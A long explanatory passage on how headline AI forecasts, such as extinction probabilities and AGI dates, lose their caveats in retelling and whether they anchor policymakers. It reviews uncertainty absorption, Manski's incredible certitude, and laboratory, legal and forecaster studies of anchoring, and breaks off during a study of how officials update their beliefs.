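# How single-number AI forecasts become fixed anchors in policy debate

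## What a complete forecast contains and what a single number leaves out

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to cause some kind of harm. Forecasters make them by surveying experts, running prediction markets, extrapolating trends in computing power, or stating their own beliefs. Many of these forecasts begin as a range of dates or a spread of probabilities, with definitions and conditions attached. Most people outside the field encounter them as a headline figure, the single probability or date that people repeat, such as "a 10 percent chance of extinction" or "AGI by 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Critics complain that headline figures become fixed anchors in policy debate. That complaint combines several claims, and each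 needs its own kind of evidence.

A recent case shows how quickly a figure can change in the retelling. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The same day, the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than". A day later, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the figure to a colleague of Hubinger's who had just resigned, and moved the deadline about six years earlier. The bullet points under Chen's headline correctly attribute the figure to Hubinger.

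### The parts of a forecast

Anyone who wants to use a forecast, or to check it later, needs to know seven things:

- the event, with a definition close enough that two people could later agree on whether it happened
- the time limit
- the probability or, for a date, the distribution over years
- the conditions (for example, that governments pass no new restrictions)
- the method, whether a survey, a model, a market or one person's judgment
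- who made the forecast
- when they made it

Well-specified questions tend to look fussy. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces a question that researchers asked experts in October 2005. They asked for the probability that the H5N1 flu virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years, and defined "efficient" as able to spread through at least two epidemiological generations of humans. With that definition, a reader in October 2008 knew what to look for.

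Hubinger's post does fairly well by this standard for a remark on social media. It has an event, a time limit, a lower bound on the probability, a named forecaster and a date, but no method. Its conditions are less clear. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger gave the figure as his personal view and later added that the risk from today's models remains low. The summary line of Maxwell's article attaches the 10 percent to a future "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from the post as CBS News quoted it. The difference matters a good deal to legislators. If 10 percent is the risk with no safeguards, new rules might remove most of it. If it is the risk that remains after everything Hubinger expects companies and governments to do, the number is much harder to use as a case for any particular rule.

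Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They would prefer forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date changes under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

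The event being forecast causes the most trouble in AI forecasting, because the labels for it are loose. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. AI Impacts instead surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two events that sound the same to a casual reader.

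"P(doom)", the informal term for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, doesn't specify a time limit or an exact outcome. Two people who both say 10 percent may seem to agree when one means extinction by 2036 and the other means any comparable disaster over the next few centuries.

### Mode, median and mean

Forecasts of dates have a further complication, because a distribution over years has several values that someone could report as "the" forecast. Take this invented distribution for AGI's arrival:

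| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Probability of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031 | 6% | 60% |
| 2032 | 5% | 65% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The mode is the most probable year, here 2027, with 15 percent. The period from 2033 to 2040 has 20 percent in total, but that is only about 2.5 percent per year. The median is the year that splits the probability in half. The running total reaches 46 percent at the end of 2029 and 54 percent at the end of 2030, so the median is 2030.

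In this forecast, the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is 8 + 15 = 23 percent. Although 2027 is the most probable single year, the odds are more than three to one against "AGI by 2027." A witness who tells a committee that "the forecast is 2027" has reported the mode accurately, but the committee will probably conclude that AGI is likely by 2027, which the forecaster considers unlikely.

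Strictly speaking, this forecast has no mean, or probability-weighted average, because nobody can average "never" with dates. Assigning a date to the last 15 percent produces a mean, but one that depends heavily on the date chosen. If that 15 percent all falls in 2060 and the probability for 2033 to 2040 is spread evenly, the mean is about 2035. Moving the 15 percent to 2100 raises the mean to about 2041, while the median stays at 2030. Leaving the 15 percent out adds the condition "if AGI arrives by 2040" and pulls the median forward to 2029, so a reporter who gives that date without the condition makes the forecast a year earlier. A range would be more informative than any of these single values. The middle 80 percent of the distribution starts in 2027 and runs to some point after 2040, or to no date at all.

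Comparing the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one can suggest a delay when nobody has changed their mind. With the invented forecast above, AGI would appear to slip from 2027 to 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers that made a similar comparison. They compared the group's old modal year with its new model's output at median parameter values, which can differ from the median forecast. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

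### Four claims that need different evidence

Detachment is the loss of a figure's range, definition, time limit, condition or source when someone repeats it. Comparing the repeats with the original statement is enough to show that it happened, but showing that it is common requires a sample of repeats that were not picked for being bad. The headlines about Hubinger are individual examples, so they are weak evidence about the press in general, and CBS News kept "more than" in its headline.

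Anchoring is the shift of a numerical judgment towards a number the person considered beforehand, and texts alone cannot show that it happened. If ten officials all give estimates near 10 percent, they may have read the same evidence. They may also be deferring to another forecaster, which means adopting that forecaster's estimate, wholly or in part, instead of forming their own. Deference can be reasonable when the other forecaster knows more. A proper test randomly assigns people to see the figure, a different figure or no figure, and then compares their estimates. Even then, people may move towards an expert's number because it carries some information, so the cleanest tests use a number that plainly carries none.

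Persistence means presenting a figure as current after its authors have revised or qualified it. The evidence for it is the date of the revision and a later date on which someone repeated the old figure. AI Futures Project has made its revisions easy to date by publishing dated medians for two of its forecasters, with entries going back to 2018. A writer in 2026 can mention what the group thought in April 2025 without it counting as persistence, provided the figure is presented as a past forecast.

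Policy effect means that the figure itself changed what officials proposed or decided, and it is the hardest of these claims to prove. A percentage in a minister's speech is weak evidence, because officials can pick a number to support what they had already decided. A convincing case would include a decision that changed after the figure came up, papers or testimony connecting the two, and some reason to think that lobbying, an election or a recent accident would not have led to the same result. There is also reason to expect the effect to be small. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, and that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because their aims, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

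Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. A journalist can omit a figure's range without changing anyone's estimate. A forecast with all its caveats might still anchor a careful reader, and it might lead lawmakers to change a law for good reasons.

### Two older accounts of why caveats disappear

Long before anyone surveyed AI researchers, James March and Herbert Simon described detachment in their book *Organizations* (1958), calling it uncertainty absorption. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes the central passage, in which March and Simon describe people drawing inferences from a body of evidence and then passing on the inferences instead of the evidence. In their example, somebody turns a mass of questionnaires into statistical tables, and everybody else works from the tables.

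The recipient of the message is then, in March and Simon's words, "severely limited in his ability to judge its correctness". He can check whether it is consistent with itself and with other messages. Otherwise he must largely accept it as it stands, relying on his confidence in the source and his knowledge of its biases. Hansen and Borch stress that, as a side effect, he becomes uncertain about the steps that removed the original uncertainty.

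The people who condense evidence need not be careless or dishonest, since an organisation could not function if its director had to read every questionnaire. With an AI survey, analysts reduce thousands of answers to a curve and the curve to a median, an aide puts the median in a briefing, and a minister quotes it. The minister's audience cannot recover the original answers from the median, but it can ask who the source was. That may be part of why the speaker's standing counts for so much when people discuss AI risk percentages.

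The economist Charles Manski places the fault earlier, with the analysts. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for policy analysis that makes exact predictions from assumptions that cannot credibly support them. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) starts from his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. An analyst can always narrow a range to a point by assuming more, but the result is less credible. Manski argues that analysts do this anyway because the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public rewards simple answers. He retells a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number" to an economist who had presented him with a range.

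Manski's main case is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the budgetary effects of bills before the US Congress. In March 2010 its director wrote to the Speaker of the House that the pending health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010 to 2019. The twenty-five-page letter contained no statement of uncertainty about that number. Yet the economist Alan Auerbach had written that, for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest analyst could often report a figure twice or half the size. *The New York Times* repeated the $138 billion without questioning it. For the decade after 2019, the same letter gave a broad range for the reduction, from a quarter to a half of one percent of gross domestic product, and Manski finds it unreasonable for uncertainty to appear only at year ten. He calls the $138 billion figure a "conventional certitude", a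 prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be.

The usual defence of single-number forecasts is practical. The economist Jerry Hausman told Manski at a conference in 1988 that a client cannot use a bound and needs a point estimate. Manski replies that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask, and that he sees no reason to think policymakers less capable. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and keep a single figure between them if the rules require one.

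Manski's term "incredible certitude" fits forecasts of AI dates better than forecasts of AI risks. "AGI by 2027" is the kind of point prediction he has in mind, while "a 10 percent chance of extinction" already expresses doubt about whether the event will happen. But the 10 percent figure doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it, or whether a few hours of argument could change it to 2 or 40. Some experts omit this on purpose because, as Issues in Science and Technology reports, they feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would convey more precision than they have. Decision-makers must then guess how strong the evidence is, and they may guess wrong.

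### Anchors, targets and focal points

Uncertainty absorption and incredible certitude both concern how a number comes to be reported without its uncertainty. Whether that number then shifts the estimate of the person who hears it is a question for psychology, and the everyday use of "anchor" confuses it. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, warn governments not to anchor their planning on comfortable futures that seem probable. Their advice is about what to prepare for and has little to do with numerical judgment.

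A deliberate target is a number that an organisation chooses to steer by. Levitt and March (1988) count this orientation to targets among the classical observations about organisational behaviour. A ministry that tells its staff to be ready for AGI by 2027 may well think AGI is unlikely by then, since even the 23 percent in the invented forecast above could be ample reason to prepare. Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend roughly this kind of planning. Governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even when they consider it improbable, and the researchers want AGI forecasts to supply similar scenarios, "not point estimates to optimize around". A planning date of 2027 in a strategy document is therefore poor evidence that anyone has changed their view of when AGI will arrive.

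People also settle on a number because each expects the others to use it. Economists call such a number a focal point. Two agencies writing a joint plan need a common date, and using a famous one avoids an argument even if neither agency believes it. Manski considers a similar defence of conventional certitudes, that general acceptance of one figure can prevent coordination failures, and grants it at most a limited role.

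One way to tell whether officials are anchored by a headline figure, working to it as a target, or using it only to coordinate is to ask them in private for their own estimates. Anchored officials will give estimates closer to the figure than they would have without it, and they may not notice its influence. Officials working to a target can give a quite different number and explain why the plan uses another. Those using the figure only to coordinate should drop it once their colleagues do. Hearing transcripts and strategy papers seldom record private estimates, let alone what the same officials would have estimated had they never heard the figure. Experiments can compare estimates made with and without it.

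## Laboratory experiments on anchoring

In most anchoring experiments, the experimenter asks participants whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then asks them to estimate the quantity. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant a high or low anchor, so a reliable difference between the two groups' estimates has to come from the anchor. These experiments provide evidence only about anchoring, not about detachment, persistence or policy effect.

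In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, so the participants had every reason to know that the number was unrelated to the question. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that got a 10 and 45 percent in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

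People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers, got a larger partial result when the big numbers came first, and did not extrapolate far enough from it.

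Anchoring may also make the ranges people state too narrow. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30 percent of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2 percent of them. They attributed this partly to anchoring, since people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough from it in either direction. A forecaster who picks a most likely year for AGI and works outwards to a 10th and a 90th percentile could make the same mistake, so even a news story that included the range might understate the uncertainty.

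### Measuring the pull of an anchor

A gap of 20 percentage points means little without knowing how far apart the anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), dealt with this by first putting their questions to a calibration group, which saw no anchors. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th, so that "low" and "high" meant the same thing for every question. Their anchoring index compares the movement in the estimates with the distance between the anchors:

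anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

Suppose researchers ask one group of officials whether the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is above or below 1 percent, and another group whether it is above or below 25 percent. If the groups' median estimates are then 4 percent and 13 percent, the anchoring index is (13 − 4)/(25 − 1) = 0.375, which means the gap between the medians is a little over a third of the gap between the anchors.

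We can't tell from this result alone whether the high anchor alarmed people or the low one reassured them. To find out, the researchers need a group without an anchor. If that group's median is 5 percent, the low anchor lowered estimates by 1 point out of a possible 4, and the high anchor raised them by 8 out of a possible 20. The 25 percent figure would then account for nearly all of the gap. People in a policy debate usually want to know the effect of a single anchor, because the complaint is about a particular famous number and not about the difference between two numbers.

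### Why estimates move

Psychologists can produce anchoring much more easily than they can explain it. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) write in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* that no theory of the wide range of anchoring effects is generally accepted.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. In this account, people start at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, move away from it until they reach the first value that seems believable. Suppose an official finds any risk between 4 and 13 percent believable. She would stop at 13 percent if she started from 25, and at 4 percent if she started from 1. The anchor determines which end of her range she reports, even though her beliefs are the same in both cases.

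According to the theory of selective accessibility, people compare a quantity with an anchor by considering whether the anchor might be the right answer, which brings to mind facts that would support it. They then base their estimate on those facts. An official who has just considered a 25 percent risk might recall alarming incidents, while one who has considered 1 percent might recall failed predictions of disaster. The anchor would then change the reasons people have in mind as well as the number they give.

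According to Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use the response scale. Ten percent sounds small to someone who has just thought about 25 percent and large to someone who has just thought about 1 percent. Two officials who saw different anchors might therefore write down 10 percent and 3 percent even though both consider the risk from AI "fairly small". If this theory is right, some anchoring in risk estimates involves no change of opinion.

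People may also take the anchor as a hint about the true value without thinking much about it, according to a model described in *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*. This would be odd when the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune, but less so when an experimenter asks whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles, because people who ask such questions usually have some reason for choosing the number.

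According to the insufficient adjustment model, people move away from an anchor in one direction and stop too soon. If so, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. Preregistered means that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data.

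In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, with anchors of about half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km higher with high anchors than with low ones. This gap was 1,629 km for people with a two-minute limit and 1,507 km for people with no limit, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another study gave 368 people well-known anchoring questions and presented each anchor as an earlier participant's answer. A time limit cut the average response time from about ten seconds to about four, but anchoring was strong with or without the limit.

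The other two studies changed the answer format. When 290 people marked distances between cities on a visual scale, high anchors led to lower estimates, the reverse of the usual effect. When 60 people chose between two possible answers by pressing a key, their answers showed no significant anchoring. Time pressure made no detectable difference in either study. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

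Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust steadily in one direction and suggest that they may instead move back and forth before settling on an answer. They also regard selective accessibility as falsified by earlier work. The evidence against the time prediction is good, but adjustment might happen too quickly for any of these time limits to interrupt it, and the key-press study fell well short of its planned 100 participants.

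### How large the effect is and what changes it

Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare high anchors with low ones. The combined effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a correction for small samples. If both groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width, a g of 0.825 means that the average person given a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80 percent of people given a low one.

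This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but that doesn't mean an anchor moves people's estimates by many percentage points. Suppose anchors of 1 and 25 percent produce average estimates of 4 and 6 percent. The anchoring index for these averages would be only about 0.08. If people mostly agreed, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, g would still be about 0.83.

Anchoring is unlikely to exist only because of selective publication. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished, but the anchoring effect remained large after they allowed for it. For the Open Anchoring Quest, Röseler, Weber and colleagues assembled individual answers from 96 studies with 21,359 participants and found no difference in anchoring between published and unpublished studies.

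However, results vary widely around the average. Schley and Weingarten estimate that about 94 percent of this variation is not due to sampling error. They found smaller or null effects when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the quantity being estimated, and when people saw it in passing without comparing it with anything (incidental anchoring). Effects were also smaller when studies paid people for accuracy or tried to debias them.

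The most important result for the argument about policy is that anchoring is weakest with random numbers, which provide the cleanest test of bias. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) found a similar pattern in 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept for giving it up. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early experiments, and non-random anchors had more influence than random ones. So 0.825 is probably too high as an estimate of pure bias, since part of it may come from people treating the anchor as a hint.

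A meta-analysis can also mislead about what causes these differences, because studies that pay participants for accuracy may differ from unpaid ones in other ways. Schley and Weingarten therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, to test the features more directly. More extreme anchors had larger effects. Keeping people's minds busy with something else (cognitive load) also increased anchoring. Debiasing reduced it, as did making the anchor less informative about the answer. Payment, which had looked helpful in the meta-analysis, made little or no difference, and a precise number had about the same effect as a round one.

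The finding on cognitive load is uncertain. Röseler (2024) reported three replications of influential anchoring studies, with 657 participants in total, and found no evidence that cognitive load or a warning beforehand changed the effect. The metastudy had about three times as many participants, which makes its result more credible, but the evidence is still too uncertain to rely much on the idea that busy officials are especially easy to anchor. Schley and Weingarten also consider their results most consistent with adjustment from the anchor or with random noise in people's judgments. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the time-pressure studies unless adjustment is something other than a steady movement in one direction.

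Existing tests can't identify which people, if any, are more prone to anchoring than others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered several anchoring questions. The average correlation between a person's susceptibility on one question and on another was about 0.13, and researchers usually want at least 0.3. Knowing that a minister stayed close to the anchor on one question would barely help you predict whether they would do so on the next. The average effect of anchoring can still be large, because an anchor can move most people even if the people who move most differ from question to question.

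Knowledge of the subject may offer some protection against anchoring. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question moved less toward the anchor, although the researchers could not assign knowledge at random. The protection is unlikely to be complete, as *What have I just done?* reports that anchors influenced even people's judgments of their own recent behaviour.

### When moving towards a number is reasonable

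A number from a spun wheel gives people no information about the United Nations, so it should not change their estimates about it. Officials who give higher estimates after hearing an expert say "10 percent" have not necessarily made a mistake, because the expert's number may be informative.

An official might put the risk of some AI catastrophe at 2 percent and then hear that an expert puts the same event, over the same period, at 10 percent. One reasonable way to combine the two estimates is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are suitable here because, under the standard rules of probability, new evidence multiplies the odds and so adds to their logarithm.

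The official's 2 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 49, with a natural logarithm of −3.89. The expert's 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, with a logarithm of −2.20. With equal weight on each, the average is −3.04, which gives odds of 1 to 21 and a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. Other weights give other answers:

| Weight on the expert's figure | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|
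| 0% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

Any of these answers could be right, depending on how much the expert knows that the official doesn't. The official makes an error if she gives the figure more weight than its reliability warrants. If the expert deserves a quarter of the weight and the official ends up at 6.8 percent, she has moved about 4 points too far. She also makes an error, though not one that would be called anchoring, if she stays at 2 percent when the expert deserves half the weight.

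An official should give an expert's forecast less weight if the expert relied on reports the official has already read, because she would be counting the same evidence twice. She should also give it less weight if the expert has no record of accurate forecasts on similar questions, or if the figure describes a different event from the one she is estimating. Suppose her own estimate of 2 percent assumes that safeguards will exist, and she hears "10 percent" without learning that it assumes no safeguards. She could give the expert a sensible weight and still reach the wrong answer. A warning about anchoring wouldn't help, because the error comes from separating the figure from its assumption.

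Tversky and Kahneman described their heuristics, including adjustment from an anchor, as usually effective but prone to systematic errors. It makes sense to start from a relevant number, but an outside observer who sees an official shift her estimate towards a forecast of 10 percent can't tell whether she moved too far.

Experiments on advice even give some reason to expect officials to revise their estimates too little. Participants give their own estimate, see someone else's, and then have a chance to revise. Röseler and colleagues note that people typically give the other person's estimate less weight than their own. They may be anchored on the number they have already committed to. An official who has already written down an estimate might therefore resist a famous number that would have influenced her strongly had she heard it first.

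An experiment could separate bias from reasonable updating by showing everyone the same figure and varying only what they learn about its source. Some people would hear that it was drawn at random, others that it came from a forecaster with a poor record, and others from one with a good record. Reasonable people would ignore the random figure and shift their estimates further toward the forecast when the forecaster had a better record. Existing results suggest that people partly do this, since less informative anchors have less effect. But in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, at least some participants shifted their estimates toward a number that should have had no effect.

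### Applying the results to AI forecasts

If the laboratory results carry over, a headline figure should have the most influence when people have to compare it with their own view. A committee member who asks a witness whether the risk is above or below 10 percent nearly reproduces the standard experimental procedure. Scrolling past the same figure in a headline is more like incidental anchoring, where effects are small or absent. The press repeating a figure is therefore weaker evidence of anchoring than it may seem.

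The weak results for anchors from other dimensions imply that "AGI by 2027" should affect people's estimates of dates more than their estimates of risk. If it does raise risk estimates, the cause is more likely inference than anchoring, because someone who expects AGI sooner may reasonably think there is less time to make it safe. More extreme figures should also have larger effects, so a 50 percent risk of catastrophe should move estimates further than a 10 percent risk, at least among people who take the source seriously. Some listeners will instead dismiss anyone who says 50 percent, and experiments with unexplained numbers can't measure how common that reaction is.

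If the metastudy's finding that knowledge reduces anchoring holds for legislators, those who know little about AI should be more susceptible than specialists. Professionals, including judges who set sentences, also show anchoring in their own field. Debiasing might help, but the negative result on warnings suggests that telling officials to beware of headline figures won't be enough.

All of these predictions extrapolate far from the laboratory. Participants usually consider one arbitrary number and answer within seconds or minutes, often about facts they could look up afterwards. Officials hear several conflicting figures over months or years, discuss them with colleagues, and can't look up the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The standard experiments don't test whether repeated exposure strengthens an anchor or whether competing figures and discussion weaken it.

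Anchoring experiments also measure estimates, while policy consists of decisions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) note in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* that irrelevant numbers bias people's judgments of their own health risks, but that researchers did not understand how anchors affect choices such as whether to treat a patient. The same gap exists for AI policy. If a legislator already thinks a 3 percent risk of catastrophe justifies a licensing law, an anchor could raise her estimate from 3 percent to 8 percent without changing her vote.

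## Experiments with professionals, officials and chains of retelling

Judges setting prison terms and juries setting damages make their decisions by choosing a number. Legal experiments therefore avoid part of the gap between estimates and choices, and many of their participants are professionals working in their own field. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 such studies with a total of 8,549 participants. The participants were 6,372 lay people and 2,177 legal professionals, a group that included 244 law students.

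Participants read or watched a case and then chose a prison term or a sum of money. The anchor might be the plaintiff's demand, the sentence the prosecutor wanted, a legal cap on damages, or something irrelevant, such as an award from a television court show.

Seeing an anchor had an average effect of d = 0.58 compared with seeing none (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). Cohen's d is nearly the same measure as Hedges' g, and 0.58 means that the average person who saw an anchor ended up closer to its side of the scale than about 72 percent of people who saw none. This is the relevant figure for a debate about one famous percentage. The gap between high and low anchors was larger, at 0.91, roughly in line with the general average of 0.825.

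Both numbers are probably too high. Correcting for publication bias lowered them to 0.40 and 0.62, although Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections work poorly when true effects differ between studies, as they probably do here.

Lawyers and judges did only slightly better than everyone else:

| Comparison | Effect on lay people (d) | Effect on legal professionals (d) |
|---|---|---|
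| Anchor against no anchor | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Few studies tested both groups on the same case, so even a real difference might be due to differences between the cases. Legal training doesn't remove anchoring, and these data can't show whether it reduces it slightly.

The source of the number made only a modest difference to its influence. In German experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues describe, participants, including professional judges, moved towards prison terms suggested by a journalist or a computer science student. They also moved towards a prosecutor's demand when they knew it was random. Across the studies with a no-anchor group, irrelevant anchors had an effect of 0.52 and relevant ones 0.59. The general literature on random anchors suggests a much larger difference,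 perhaps because many of the "irrelevant" numbers in these studies were still awards or sentences from other cases.

Some of the results also complicate predictions about AI policy drawn from the general literature. Asking people whether the right answer was above or below the anchor made no difference in the studies with a no-anchor group (0.59 with the question, 0.58 without). A forecast of "10 percent" may therefore influence an official even if nobody asks whether the true figure is higher or lower. But these participants met the anchor in a case they had to decide, which is quite different from scrolling past a headline. Very high anchors tended to have smaller effects than moderate ones, the reverse of what the metastudy found, although the difference was not significant. A forecast of a 50 percent risk of catastrophe may not move people more than a forecast of 10 percent.

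It is also unclear whether a second witness with a different number would help. A competing figure reduced the effect from 0.63 to 0.40 in comparisons of an anchor with no anchor, but in comparisons of high and low anchors, the effect was larger in the studies with a competing figure.

The law requires people to turn a judgment into a number but gives them little guidance on how. In one experiment, a higher demand from the plaintiff raised the damages people awarded without changing how badly they thought the plaintiff had been hurt, which is what scale distortion theory would predict.

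### Economic forecasters and last month's figure

Professional forecasters may anchor on figures they know well. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, studied average forecasts of monthly US economic data, such as retail sales and consumer confidence, from the early 1990s to March 2006. They suspected that forecasters stayed too close to the most recent figures, and wrote the suspicion as a weighted average:

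forecast = λ × (unbiased expectation) + (1 − λ) × (recent value)

The unbiased expectation already takes the recent value into account as far as it deserves, so any weight in the second term is excess. Nobody can observe the unbiased expectation directly. But if forecasters stop too close to the recent value, the actual figure should on average land further out than the forecast. Replacing the unbiased expectation with the forecast plus its expected error, and rearranging, gives

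expected error = γ × (forecast − recent value), where γ = (1 − λ)/λ

Here the error is the actual figure minus the forecast. Suppose last month's consumer confidence index was 100, the unbiased expectation for this month is 110, and forecasters put 40 percent of the weight on last month's figure and the rest on the unbiased expectation. They will forecast 106. The actual figure will average 110, so the error will average 4 points, two-thirds of the 6-point gap between the forecast and last month's figure. Campbell and Sharpe used this relationship to infer the weight from the errors.

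They estimated γ at 0.71 for consumer confidence, which implies a weight of about 40 percent on the previous month's value, and at 0.25 for retail sales, which implies about 20 percent. For each of ten series, they tried both the previous month's value and the average of the previous three months as the anchor. Using whichever anchor fitted better, they found statistically significant bias in eight of the ten series.

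This doesn't prove that the forecasters were irrational, as Campbell and Sharpe point out. A forecaster whose reputation depends on how she compares with her rivals might benefit from giving less weight to her private information and staying near the common view. The researchers also checked whether their result depended on assuming that forecasters try to minimise squared errors, a measure that penalises big misses heavily. They got very similar estimates with a method that penalises errors in proportion to their size, though this check can't rule out concern for reputation.

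Averaging could also produce some of the pattern. Suppose every forecaster starts from last month's figure of 100 and has a private but noisy clue about this month. Each sensibly gives her clue a weight of 60 percent, because it might be wrong. If the clues average 110, the average forecast is 106. But much of the noise cancels out across forecasters, so someone who could see all the clues should forecast closer to 110. The average forecast is then too cautious even though no individual made a mistake.

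People who used the forecasts seem to have allowed for the bias. In the minutes around each release, US Treasury yields responded to the unpredictable part of the surprise and hardly at all to the part that anchoring made predictable. Bond traders had money at stake and a new result to learn from every month, while officials who hear probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no such record.

The study is rather indirect evidence about headline figures, because Campbell and Sharpe did not randomly assign anything and the anchor they studied was a past value of the series being forecast. The closest parallel in AI would be a forecaster who gets new evidence but moves her AGI date too little from last year's.

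### Whether officials notice the width of a range

Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested officials more directly in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* They recruited 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and by video call. About 21 percent were policymakers, 40 percent were policy practitioners such as aid agency staff, and 39 percent were researchers. The policymakers were mostly programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff, whose briefings ministers often rely on.

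In the main experiment, participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results from two further studies of the programme and assigned probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were good or bad news, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

From the answers, Vivalt and Coville calculated the weight each person gave to the new results:

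new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

A k of 0 means ignoring the study, and a k of 1 means adopting its result. For someone who follows the standard rules of probability (a Bayesian) and whose beliefs form a bell curve, the right weight is

k = (variance of old belief) ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

An official might expect a programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and then read a study that found a rise of 4 points. If the study's 95 percent confidence interval runs 2 points either side of its result, k, the weight she gives the study, should be about 0.49 and her new estimate about 3.0. If the interval runs 5 points either side, k should be about 0.13 and her estimate about 2.3. If she moves to 2.7 in both cases, she has given a precise study and an imprecise one the same weight, which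 Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect.

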